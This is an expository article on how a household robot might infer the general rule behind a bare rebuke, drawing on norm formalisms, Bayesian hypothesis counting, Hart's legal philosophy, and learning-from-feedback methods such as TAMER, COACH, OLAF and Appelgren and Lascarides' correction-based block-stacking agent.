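# Inferring the general rule behind a rebuke such as "don't do that"

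## What "don't do that" leaves open

A rebuke is an objection to something the listener did or is doing, often with no mention of what was wrong with it. People teach one another a good deal of everyday conduct this way, and anyone who shares a home or workplace with a robot is likely to try teaching it the same way. Stopping is easy, but the listener also has to infer a general rule from a single instance to avoid the same objection later, with a different object in a different room. Roboticists, linguists, psychologists and philosophers of law have each studied parts of this inference.

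A household robot is clearing a desk while Ana works at it. The robot picks up her half-full coffee mug and carries it over her laptop, and Ana says, "Don't do that." She doesn't give a reason, but most people would infer it at once because they know what coffee does to a keyboard.

"Don't do that" does not identify the action. "That" could mean carrying the mug, lifting it, reaching across Ana, or clearing the desk at all. The object is also unclear. Ana may care about this mug, her belongings generally, or any open container, and she may want to protect this laptop or everything a spill would ruin. The rule may also depend on context, since she may mind only while she is working, or only while there is coffee in the mug. Nor is it clear who must follow the rule. Ana may carry coffee across the keyboard herself every morning and see no inconsistency in objecting when a machine does it.

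Finally, Ana's rebuke could express a norm, a preference, or a one-off order. A norm is a standard that a community expects its members, or those in a certain role, to follow. A preference is what Ana wants, without a claim that others should want or do the same. A one-off order holds only for the present occasion.

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a norm as N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩, which covers several of these unknowns. S is the community, C is the context, A is the action, D marks the action as prescribed or prohibited, f is how strongly people demand compliance of each other, and P is how widely they comply. The demand separates a norm from a preference. People demand that everyone queue for coffee, but they don't demand that everyone put milk in it, even though many do. "Don't do that" specifies D, and Ana's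 tone of voice may hint at f, but the robot has to find the rest elsewhere.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a 2019 paper on what a machine would need to learn norms, argues that instructions always underspecify both the action and the context, so Ana is not unusually terse. Context alone includes the place, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role. The paper also treats disapproval as clear evidence of a violated prohibition. That seems too quick for a case like Ana's, because the paper's example is someone scolding a queue-jumper, where everybody already knows the norm. Ana's rebuke alone shows the robot only that one person objects, which is not enough evidence for tests that distinguish norms from preferences.

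There is some data on how far prohibitions carry from one setting to another. Malle and colleagues showed 80 online participants pictures of everyday scenes, among them a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked them to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. They then took the ten most common answers of each type for each of eight scenes. Of the prescriptions, 87.5% turned up for one scene only; of the prohibitions, 46% did. So roughly half of the bans held in at least one other scene and half did not, which gives a robot no safe default about context. (These were bans that people could list for familiar places, so the figure is at best a rough guide to what people object to at a desk.)

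### Counting the readings

The ambiguity can be counted. A feature is a measurable property of a situation or movement, and six yes-or-no features describe what the robot did: the object is a mug, it holds liquid, it is Ana's, it passes over the laptop, Ana is working, and the carrier is a robot. If rules can only join features with "and", as in "nothing that is a mug and holds liquid may pass over the laptop", then each rule either requires or ignores each feature. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduces machine learning with rules of this form in *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of his textbook *Machine Learning*. All six features are true of the robot's act, so all 2^6 = 64 such rules fit it. They range from a rule that requires all six features to one that requires none and therefore forbids everything.

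These rules all prohibit carrying the mug over the laptop, but they differ on almost everything else. In the table below, Ana is still working and the robot is still doing the carrying.

| Features the rule requires | Ana's full mug, carried around the laptop | A guest's glass of water, over the laptop | Ana's empty mug, over the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds liquid, over the laptop | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
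| Mug, over the laptop | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Mug, Ana's | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Ana working, robot carrier | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| All six | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Each of the 64 rules could have the force of a norm, a preference or a one-off order, which makes 192 readings. Mitchell compares a learner that may ask about new cases to someone playing twenty questions, where the best question splits the remaining candidates in half. At that rate, the robot would need six yes-or-no answers to settle the features ("would it be all right if the mug were empty?") and eight in total to settle the force as well, which is more than most people would put up with after every rebuke.

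The count of 192 is too low because it leaves out speed, height and tilt. It is also based on one level of description, "laptop", when Ana might mean this laptop, any laptop or any electronic device. A robot, moreover, starts from raw measurements rather than six ready-made features. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a study of how robots learn what people want from demonstrations and language together, a robot arm delivers a coffee mug in a space with a table, a laptop and a person, much like Ana's desk. The arm represents the scene as 19 numbers for positions and rotations, only some of which matter to any given user. There are 2^19, or 524,288, ways to choose which ones.

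The result also depends on restricting rules to those that join features with "and". Six yes-or-no features distinguish 64 possible situations, and without that restriction a rule can forbid any set of them. About 9 × 10^18 such rules forbid the act Ana objected to, and for any other situation, exactly half of those rules forbid it and half allow it. Mitchell concludes more generally that a learner with no prior assumptions about the rule has no rational basis for classifying any case it has not seen.

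Even with only the 64 "and" rules, the robot makes implausible predictions if it weights them all equally. A new case that lacks one of the six features falls under 32 of the 64 rules, whichever feature it lacks. The robot would therefore predict that sending the mug around the laptop is as likely to annoy Ana as carrying a guest's coffee straight over it. It needs some reason to give certain features more weight than others.

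### Hats and dice

People have the same trouble with each other. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines two fathers teaching their sons about hats in church. One tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. The other takes off his own hat at the door and tells his son to look, because this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to work out whether it matters that his father used his left hand, did it slowly, or put the hat under the seat. Hart says the boy is guided by common sense, his knowledge of the kinds of things and purposes that adults think important, and his sense of what sort of occasion going to church is.

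Ana's robot is worse off than this boy in one respect, because it has no example to copy. The boy can copy the whole performance, including the use of the left hand, and probably be safe. The robot learns from the rebuke only that one performance was wrong, and it still has to get the mug to the kitchen.

Hart thinks that spelling out a rule in a longer sentence, as the first father did, helps less than it appears to. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers cars, but its wording does not settle whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. He argues that no rule-maker can close every such gap in advance, because we do not know all the combinations of circumstances that will arise, and our aims are unsettled until they do. Whoever banned vehicles wanted quiet, but had never weighed quiet against children's pleasure in toy cars. Similarly, if Ana had said "no drinks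 over the laptop", she might still have had no view about a sealed flask.

Wittgenstein gives a shorter example in *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone asks him to show the children a game, he teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. The protest is fair, even though the person surely didn't need to have thought of excluding dice when he made the request.

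The dice and the toy car are different sorts of unforeseen case. The speaker had never thought about dice but knows his answer as soon as they come up, whereas he has to make up his mind about the toy car. Both sorts of case will turn up on Ana's desk, so a robot that searches for the exact rule in her head will sometimes be searching for a rule she hasn't formed yet.

### Weighing the readings

Bayes' rule is the standard way to state how background knowledge and a new piece of evidence combine. Call each candidate rule a hypothesis, h, and the probability it has before the rebuke its prior. After the rebuke, r, the probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior multiplied by how likely that rebuke would be if the hypothesis were true:

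P(h | r) ∝ P(r | h) × P(h)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot starts out thinking "do not touch Ana's mug" and "no liquid over the laptop" are equally likely rules. Under the mug rule, Ana would probably have objected when the robot grasped the mug, so the chance that she first objects when it is over the laptop is 0.1. Under the laptop rule, that chance is 0.8. After her rebuke, the probability of the laptop rule is therefore 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If the robot had initially thought the mug rule three times as likely as the laptop rule, the laptop rule's probability after the rebuke would be only about 73%.

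If all 64 rules made the rebuke equally likely, it would not change their prior ranking. In practice the likelihoods differ, partly because of the speaker's choice of words and partly because of the size principle. Under that principle, if examples are drawn from the rule's own cases, narrower rules that fit them gain probability.

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which listeners expect speakers to follow certain maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under the maxim of relevance (Grice called it "relation"), what they say should bear on the matter at hand. Relevance implies that Ana's "that" refers to something the robot is doing now. Quantity suggests that she expects the robot to work out the rest, which favours rules that anyone could guess from the scene over private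 ones, such as a dislike of having her mug moved on Tuesdays. This evidence is weaker than it would be in a calm conversation, because people who see coffee swaying over a keyboard do not stop to choose their words.

A robot also has to turn whichever rule it settles on into movement. Many systems do this with a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, usually as a weighted sum of features. The robot tries to maximize this score. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from researchers at MIT and New York University, uses a reward function for a robot carrying coffee near a laptop. The score of a whole movement is R = θ · Φ, where Φ lists the movement's features and θ lists the weights the user gives them.

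Suppose the robot at Ana's desk loses one point for every metre it travels and another w points for every metre it carries liquid above the laptop. The direct route is 1 metre long, 0.3 of it over the laptop, and the way around is 1.4 metres. The robot goes straight across if it has no feature for liquid above the laptop, or if it has the feature but w is below about 1.33. A bad movement can therefore come from a missing feature or a wrong weight, and Ana's words are the same in both cases. A weighted sum also turns a prohibition into a penalty that a long enough detour can outweigh. With w at 2 the robot goes around, but if a pile of books stretches the detour to 2 metres, it will carry the mug over the laptop again.

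FLEX, the system in the MIT and New York University paper, infers only which features the person has in mind. It works from spoken or typed corrections. A correction is any human input that changes a robot's behaviour during or after an error, and a rebuke is one kind. Formally, FLEX applies Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, so every set of features starts out equally likely. In practice, it uses a language model, an AI system trained on text, to propose the features instead of calculating them, so the model supplies the ordinary knowledge that Hart credits to the boy in church.

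### Two ways to get the scope wrong

The scope of a rule is the set of actions, objects, situations, agents and times to which it applies. Over-generalization means applying the rule to cases the speaker did not mean to forbid, as when the robot refuses to clear any mugs after Ana's rebuke. Under-generalization means failing to apply it to cases the speaker did mean to forbid, as when the robot avoids carrying coffee over her laptop but carries it over her phone. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses a coffee task that can expose this second failure, since the user's underlying rule covers a phone as well as a laptop and the objects on the table change between corrections.

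The robot's rule can be too wide and too narrow at the same time. Suppose Ana minds liquid over the laptop, which is two of the six features. A guess over-generalizes if it leaves out a feature that her rule requires, and under-generalizes if it includes one that her rule doesn't require. Of the 64 possible guesses, one is right, 3 only over-generalize, 15 only under-generalize, and 45 do both. "No mugs over the laptop" does both, since it allows the glass of water and forbids the empty mug.

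Ana is also more likely to notice when the robot under-generalizes, because she sees the coffee above her phone. She then objects again, which gives the robot another example. If the robot over-generalizes, it leaves a mug where it was, and she may never connect that with something she said on Monday.

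## Finding the behaviour the rebuke refers to

When Ana speaks, the robot has been moving for four seconds. Suppose it spent the first 1.5 seconds lifting her mug, the next 1.5 turning towards the kitchen, and the last second carrying the mug over the laptop. Her "that" refers to something it did in those four seconds, or possibly to something it was about to do. She spoke a little after whatever prompted her to object, so the robot has to work backwards from the moment she spoke.

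### Allowing for reaction time

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method for training software agents through signals of approval and disapproval. They treat the trainer's reaction time as random, with a probability density f(x) for a delay of x seconds. If a movement began b seconds before the signal and ended a seconds before it, its credit is

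c = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

which is the probability that this movement prompted the signal. The credits of all recent movements add up to 1. Knox and Stone set f to zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that nobody reacts faster than that.

The result depends heavily on the shape of f. Knox and Stone illustrate the method using a gamma distribution (a lopsided hump with a long tail) with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues ran TAMER on a robot, treating every delay from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds as equally likely. *Deep TAMER* (2017), which extends the method to agents that learn from images, treats every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely. Under this last assumption, carrying the mug over the laptop gets (1.0 − 0.2) / (4 − 0.2), or 21% of the credit. The table gives the other results, with the gamma curve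 cut off below 0.2 seconds and rescaled.

| Assumed delay | Lifting (4.0 to 2.5 s before) | Turning (2.5 to 1.0 s before) | Over the laptop (last 1.0 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 s, all equally likely | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gamma curve | under 1% | 15% | 85% |
| 0.2 to 4 s, all equally likely | 39.5% | 39.5% | 21% |

With the widest range, the robot blames lifting the mug nearly twice as much as holding it over the keyboard. This may do little harm in a long training session, where lifting will also be praised and the mistakes can average out, but they can't average out after a single rebuke.

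TAMER then uses the credits to update its prediction of what the trainer will approve of. Write h for the signal (−1 for a rebuke), φ for the features of each movement, w for their weights and α for the size of the learning step:

error = h − w · Σcφ

w ← w + α × error × Σcφ

If all the weights start at zero and α is 0.5, the weight for "holding Ana's mug" falls to −0.5, because the feature is true during all three movements and its credits sum to 1. With the widest delay range, "over the laptop" has a credit of only 0.21, so its weight falls to about −0.11. The robot would mainly learn to avoid holding the mug, which is the over-generalization that leaves dirty mugs on desks. With the narrowest range, both weights fall to −0.5. Good timing removes the bias against holding the mug, but it can't separate two features that were both present when Ana objected.

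Knox and Stone tested TAMER in two simulated tasks. In the first, nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. A comparable learner without a human trainer took about 120 games to reach 50 lines, although methods that searched directly for good strategies cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. Tetris moves came slowly enough for people to judge each one. In the second task, 19 people trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. The delay formula mattered here because the car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label single actions. The human-trained cars still did better over twenty attempts than cars that learned alone.

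All these trainers pressed keys. Ana has to find words, which probably takes longer, so a robot that listens for speech needs a curve with longer delays. It should also count back from her first syllable, because saying "don't do that" takes most of a second.

### What the objection means

After the agent finds the moment an objection refers to, it must still work out what the objection conveys about that moment. TAMER treats a negative signal as a low score for the act. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the act's consequences, so the agent can pick the action with the highest predicted score without planning ahead. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), a mathematical analysis, warns that TAMER learns bad behaviour when this assumption fails. If Ana ignored later consequences and praised the robot only when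 a mug reached the sink, a TAMER agent would have no reason to pick the mug up.

MacGlashan and colleagues questioned a different assumption, that the same act always earns the same feedback. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square without walking on green ones. For the first two runs, the dog was bad (it cut through the green), alright (it avoided the green by a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third run, every dog took the detour, and participants rated the dog's first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 among participants whose dog had been bad, −18.3 among those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good.

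The researchers conclude that feedback compares an act with the learner's usual behaviour. They model it with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q − V, where Q is the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and then carrying on as usual, and V is the total to expect from carrying on as usual throughout. Suppose carrying coffee over the keyboard is worth −10 to Ana, carrying it over a corner of the laptop −4, and going around 0. If the robot always crosses the keyboard, the corner route has an advantage of +6 and she might say "better". If it always goes around, the same route has an advantage of −4 and she rebukes it. The robot would therefore be wrong to treat an earlier "better" as permission to take the corner route.

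The dog data only partly fit this formula. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet the alright dogs that took the detour a third time got the harshest average rating. People may have been punishing these dogs for failing to improve.

On this account, the robot should look for whatever it did differently from usual. If it has carried mugs over the laptop all week without complaint and today moved twice as fast, the rebuke may be about its speed. This doesn't help on the robot's first day at the desk, when neither it nor Ana has any usual behaviour to compare with.

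MacGlashan and colleagues built the idea into an algorithm called COACH, which makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the feedback. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only three of the five and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test, the trainer gave many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay near a ball, and later gave a single reward for staying. TAMER lowered its score for staying because the signal was weaker, and the robot drove off. The only trainer was an expert, so this was more a demonstration than a trial with ordinary users.

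A rebuke may also be a request for immediate action, such as undoing what was just done. *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) follows up on the researchers' earlier finding that people use praise and criticism differently when they train a learning agent. In this line of work, people played a game in which they trained a simulated robot called Sophie in a virtual kitchen. In one version, Sophie could undo an action that the player disliked. According to CogSci Summaries, a site that summarises research papers, players then felt less ignored when they gave negative rewards, and Sophie learned faster. The faster learning doesn't prove that people meant "undo it", because going back also gives a learner another try at the same decision.

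Still, at Ana's desk it works better to take the rebuke as "undo that" than as "stop", which would leave the robot holding the coffee over her keyboard. Undoing the action also lets the robot test its guess. If it moves the mug back to the near side of the laptop and Ana returns to her work, she was probably objecting to the carrying. If she keeps objecting, it can put the mug down as well. This method doesn't work once the coffee has spilled, because the robot can't undo a spill.

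### Rebukes as messages

A rebuke could instead be a message about how the robot ought to behave, interpreted like any other remark. In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared this idea with the view that people use rewards and punishments as incentives, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They modelled a learner that considers many possible policies, or rules for choosing an action in each situation, and uses Bayes' rule to favour those that make the teacher's feedback most likely.

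The two views predict different behaviour when a teacher praises steps along the way. Suppose an owner praises a dog for every step along a path to the house. If the dog takes praise as a message, it learns the route and goes inside, but if it wants as much praise as possible, it keeps walking back and forth along the path. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle, which teachers should avoid creating if they mean their praise as an incentive.

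In their first experiment, 39 online participants watched 24 different dogs each take one step on a grid of nine squares. Participants responded on a slider that ran from an electric shock through scolding and praise to treats. Thirty-six of the 39 created at least one positive reward cycle. Mixing words and physical rewards on one scale might have confused people, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 others. Cycles appeared for 36 of 40 people given only physical rewards and punishments, and for 35 of 40 given only verbal ones.

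People might stop rewarding intermediate steps once a dog has learned the task. In a further experiment, 37 participants trained one dog that improved over several days. At the end, a pointless six-step loop still earned the dog an average reward of 0.67, on a scale where a few treats counted as 1. When another 41 participants watched a dog perform perfectly for seven days, the average for the loop fell to 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. These participants still praised the correct steps, but less.

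In the most direct test, 180 people trained virtual dogs that learned from their feedback. Two of the dogs' learning algorithms treated the feedback as messages, and four tried to maximize it. People could teach every type of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as messages reliably learned to go into the house. The others collected praise on the path, and their trainers did not reduce the praise to stop them. The broad pattern was the same when another 180 people trained dogs that never made random moves.

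This is good evidence that people do not design their feedback for a reward-maximizer, but most of it concerns praise. Ho and colleagues point out that the two views make identical predictions when the lesson is only which of several actions to choose, and a single "don't do that" is close to that case. Ana is also trying to work, whereas the participants had agreed to teach. (Her motives for objecting matter too, and they bear on whether she is stating a norm.)

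In the first experiment, 15 participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 mostly punished any step into the garden and rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. So a rebuke may mean that a place is off limits or that a movement was a mistake. When Ana rebukes the robot at her desk, she could mean that coffee should never be above the laptop, or that this was a bad way to get to the kitchen.

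Later work has kept the distinction between scores and guidance. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies TAMER as a method that replaces the task's reward with predicted human approval, and COACH as one that uses feedback to guide the policy directly.

### Why now and not earlier

Ana said nothing while the robot lifted the mug and turned. TAMER doesn't update during silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. But Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) noted that some trainers use a lack of feedback as a signal, so Ana's silence is some evidence that she didn't object to the lift.

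Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, measured how much can be learned from when people intervene. They used recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm as it put blocks into holes of matching colours. The arm sometimes aimed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and people could take hold of it and move it at any time. The recordings contain 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections, all of them physical.

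The researchers trained a neural network to predict the probability that a person would have intervened by each moment, given the arm's movement and a possible goal. Its inputs included how directly the arm was heading for the goal and how far it strayed from a smooth path. The increase in this probability from one moment to the next gives the chance of an intervention at exactly that time. Bayes' rule then runs the inference backwards:

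P(g | t, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)

Here g is the goal, t is the time of the intervention and ξ is the arm's planned movement. All goals start out equally likely. Knox and Stone chose a delay curve in advance, whereas this method uses data to learn when people intervene and how that timing depends on what the robot was doing.

Wang and colleagues compared three estimates of the person's goal. One used timing, another used where the person gripped the arm and which way they first moved it, and the third combined the two. The combined estimate was the most accurate for corrections made within the first 90% of the movement. When they included later corrections, it was less accurate than the estimate from grip and direction alone. Timing also did not improve the estimate once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal.

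A spoken rebuke has no grip or release point, so timing might be more useful to Ana's robot than it was to this arm. This is a guess, because the study did not include speech, and the researchers analysed the recordings afterwards instead of running the method on a live robot.

Their data also suggest that the delay before an objection is not just reaction time, since many people waited until the end of a movement to step in. In an earlier study, the same group found that people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. Ana may have disliked the turn towards the laptop but waited to see where the mug was going. If so, a robot that read her silence during the turn as approval would be wrong.

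The same uncertainty affects systems that learn from spoken corrections. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes OLAF, a system that uses a language model to learn from remarks such as "Stop what you're doing. You should move closer to the cup." Earlier robots with language models could follow such corrections but did not learn from them. OLAF updates the neural network that turns what the robot sees into movement, so that the robot doesn't repeat the mistake.

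To learn from such a remark by relabelling, a system has to replace some of the robot's past actions with better ones. "Stop" indicates roughly where the faulty actions end, but not where they begin. If the relabelling starts too late, the robot keeps the approach that led to the error, but if it starts too early, it overwrites good steps, such as the way the robot lifted the mug. OLAF raised success rates by an average of 20.0% in simulated and physical tasks, but this figure measures the whole system, not how often OLAF changed the right steps. OLAF would also get less information from Ana's rebuke, because she names no better action.

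### Foreseen steps, omissions and whole plans

Suppose Ana had spoken a second earlier, as the robot finished its turn and the mug was about to pass over the laptop. Any method that considers only past actions would link her rebuke to the turn or the lift, when she was objecting to something that hadn't happened yet. People do this often enough to matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006) reported that people used a reward signal to guide a robot's next actions as well as to judge its past ones.

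A rebuke can be about what someone seems about to do. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, give the example of shouting at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street but has done nothing harmful yet. They adapted TAMER for the humanoid robot Nexi, which announced its next action ("left", "right") while it carried out the current one. The trainer had one pair of buttons for feedback on the current action and another for the announced one. The software kept a separate record of announced actions and spread credit over it with the same delay formula.

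This lets a robot learn from an accident that never happens, such as spilling coffee on a laptop. Knox and colleagues showed that Nexi could learn simple behaviours, such as facing its trainer, but did not report a comparison of training with and without feedback on intentions. Ana also has no separate buttons for the two kinds of feedback. Knox and colleagues proposed telling them apart by pitch and volume, and the wording may help too. If these cues aren't enough, the robot can still include its next planned step among the things "that" might mean.

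An omission is harder to find in the robot's records. Ana may be objecting because the robot didn't wait for her to close the laptop, and may not mind the route. The wheeled robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained could choose "do nothing" as one of its five actions, so feedback could also apply to inaction. This works if the robot stood still when it should have moved, but not if it left out a pause in the middle of a movement, because its log for those four seconds contains only a lift, a turn and a carry. If the robot normally waits, a comparison with its past behaviour might reveal the omission.

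Ana may also object to the whole plan of clearing her desk. COACH can apply feedback to a long history of decisions using an eligibility trace, a record in which each past decision loses a fixed fraction of its weight at every step. The wheeled robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds. Its ordinary trace kept 95% of the weight at each step, so a decision lost half its weight in about 0.45 seconds. A longer trace kept 99.99%, so a decision took nearly four minutes to lose half its weight. MacGlashan and colleagues attached the long trace only to the strongest reward, so their trainer could praise a whole sequence of decisions but criticize only the last moment or so.

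Using the long trace for a rebuke would not solve Ana's problem. It would spread blame almost equally over lifting, turning and carrying, but also over whatever the robot did in the minutes before it reached her desk, such as watering the plants. The robot needs to know which actions belonged to the same plan, and its task list is a better guide to that than timing. If it groups the actions wrongly, it will put down the mug and reach for her stapler, and Ana will have to object again.

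## What the wording and the conversation reveal

Timing can show the robot which moment Ana disliked, but not what she disliked about it. Her words can help with that. "No, not over the laptop" names a place, and "no, slowly" names a better way of moving. Even a bare "no", like any utterance, has to connect in meaning to what someone has just said or done, a requirement linguists call discourse coherence.

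### What a coherent "no" implies

A correction usually rejects only part of what it answers. In *Interactive task learning via embodied corrective feedback*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2020) give the example of someone who says that Mary ate the last sandwich and is told, "No, it was Tom." The reply denies that Mary ate it, but not that somebody did. The paper applies the same analysis to physical actions. On this account, a coherent correction must be true and conflict with some part of the action it corrects.

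Suppose Ana says, "No, drinks go around the laptop." The robot can infer that this is a rule and that it has just broken it. If it broke the rule, the mug must contain a drink, even if the robot thought the mug was empty, and the robot's path must have counted as over the laptop, even if it thought it had kept to the side.

A bare "no" implies only that the robot broke some rule. All 64 of the "and" rules counted earlier are consistent with that, because each forbids what the robot did. Coherence narrows the choice only when Ana names something or has corrected the robot before.

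### Red blocks on blue blocks

In the 2020 study, a simulated agent had to stack ten coloured blocks into one, two or three towers. It could put one block on another or take it off again. It knew that every block had to end up in a tower, but not that the towers also had to obey further rules. These took three forms, shown here with red and blue, though any colours could appear:

- r₁: every red block must be on a blue block, or ∀x. red(x) → ∃y. blue(y) ∧ on(x, y)
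- r₂: every blue block must have a red block on it, or ∀y. blue(y) → ∃x. red(x) ∧ on(x, y)
- r₃: no tower may contain more than n red blocks, where n is 1, 2 or 3

The agent didn't know any colour words either. It saw each block's colour as three numbers and had to learn which numbers people call "red". A simulated teacher objected whenever a move had to be undone before the towers could satisfy the rules.

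The teacher said, "No, red blocks should be on blue blocks," for both r₁ and r₂. The everyday sentence "Mugs go on coasters" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean that every mug needs a coaster or that every coaster needs a mug, but people know what coasters are for. Appelgren and Lascarides chose colours so that common sense would not help, because some workplace rules are just as arbitrary. Their example is an Amazon rule that packages containing batteries must have the label on the left.

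Stress can distinguish the two rules in speech, but it is easy to match stress to the wrong rule. An earlier version of the study, *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2019), matches stress on "red" with r₁, while the 2020 paper matches it with r₂. The later version is more plausible, because someone who says "red blocks should be on BLUE blocks" takes the red blocks for granted and objects to what is under them, which is r₁. The agent read text, so it could not use stress.

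It used coherence instead. Write G for the true set of rules, a for the agent's last move, u for the teacher's sentence, and V(r, a) for "move a violates rule r". Then u is a coherent correction of a exactly when

Corr(a, u) ↔ (r₁ ∈ G ∧ V(r₁, a)) ∨ (r₂ ∈ G ∧ V(r₂, a))

Suppose the agent has just put one block on another, and the teacher points at the tower to show that these two blocks are the problem. If she means r₁, the top block is red and the lower one is not blue. If she means r₂, the top block is not red and the lower one is blue.

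In both cases, one of the teacher's colour words does not fit the block in question. This is the main difference between a correction and an instruction. If she had said "put a red block on a blue block" beforehand, the agent could have looked for a red block and a blue block and stored them as examples of the words. After a correction under r₁, the lower block is an example of what "blue" does not mean, and an agent that treated the sentence as a description would wrongly store that block as an example of "blue". The 2020 agent used these negative examples to work out which rule the teacher meant, but it built its model of each colour from positive examples only.

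The agent compares the two rules using Bayes' rule. Suppose it is 80% sure that the top block is red and gives even odds that the lower one is blue. The two rules start out equally likely, so their priors cancel. Rule r₁ has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and r₂ has a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The agent is now 80% sure that the teacher meant r₁ and that the lower block is not blue, which it previously thought was 50% likely.

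If neither case reaches 70%, the agent asks a question such as "Is the block I just placed red?" From either answer, it can work out which rule the teacher meant and the colours of both blocks. At Ana's desk, this kind of question would be easier for her to answer than one about the rule itself, because she only has to look.

A move can also break a rule by using up something the agent will need later. If the agent puts a yellow block on the last free blue one, a red block may be left on the table with no blue block to go on. The teacher then says the same sentence but points at the red block. Similarly, Ana might object when the robot puts an empty mug on her only coaster, because she is about to fetch a full one.

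The agent also learns from what the teacher leaves out. Sometimes the last move leaves the agent able to satisfy either of two rules but not both. A cooperative speaker would then mention both, so when the teacher mentions only one, the agent infers that this rule was enough to make the move wrong. If Ana says only "not over the laptop", the robot can conclude that the route was wrong at any speed.

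Appelgren and Lascarides compared this agent with two others. One learned nothing between problems and only avoided repeating a move that the teacher had already corrected in the current problem. The other learned from the teacher's "no" and from her pointing but ignored the rest of what she said. Each agent worked through 50 problems for each of 50 sets of rules. The table gives the average number of mistakes per set.

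| Rules in the set | No learning between problems | "No" and pointing | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One r₃ rule and one r₁ or r₂ rule | 200.4 | 75.1 | 15.1 |
| Two r₁ or r₂ rules | 241.8 | 100.0 | 25.7 |
| Three r₁ or r₂ rules | 288 | 126 | 38 |

The agent that used the whole sentence made 70% to 80% fewer mistakes than the one that had only "no" and pointing. This is an imperfect measure of how many extra mistakes a bare "no" causes. The comparison agent could see where the teacher pointed, so it had more information than Ana's robot would. But it sometimes tested a guess by making a move that might break a rule, and each failed test counted as a mistake, whereas the full agent could ask about a colour.

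### Replies that depend on earlier ones

People rarely repeat a full explanation. They use anaphora, expressions whose meaning depends on something earlier in the conversation. The teacher in the 2020 study could say "no, that is wrong for the same reason" or "no, that is not red either", and the agent had to work out which earlier correction she meant.

When the teacher says "the same reason", the agent looks for the most recent correction that could supply a reason. It then infers that both moves broke the same rule, even if it hasn't yet identified that rule. If the teacher had instead repeated "red blocks should be on blue blocks", she might have meant rule r₁ the first time and rule r₂ the second.

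"Not red either" takes more inference to interpret. Suppose the teacher first says that red blocks should be on blue blocks, then corrects a second move with a rule about different colours, and then says "that is not red either" about a third. "Either" implies that an earlier block was not red. The second correction can't supply that block, so the agent returns to the first. Of the first correction's two readings, only r₂ implies that the top block was not red. The agent therefore concludes that the rule is r₂, that the top blocks in the first and third moves are not red, and that the blocks beneath them are blue.

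These replies helped most when the true rules included both r₁ and r₂ for the same pair of colours. In those cases, the average number of mistakes fell from 17.7 to 11.8. The agent initially assigns each rule a low probability, so after accepting r₁ it is slow to accept r₂ as well. The link between corrections helps to overcome this. For other sets of rules the averages also fell, but the median difference was around zero.

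The same kind of link would help Ana's robot. Suppose that after the first rebuke it carries a guest's glass of water over her laptop while she works, and she says, "No, same problem." The glass is not a mug and is not Ana's, so a rule that covers both acts can't require that the object be a mug or that it belong to her. The rule may still require or ignore each of the other four features, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 of the 64 candidates. If she had said only "no" again, she could have been enforcing a second rule, and all 64 candidates for the first would have remained.

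The agent could also treat the teacher's silence as approval. Doing so reduced average mistakes from 23.6 to 22.3 with two rules and from 38.3 to 35.5 with three, a small gain given that this teacher was always watching.

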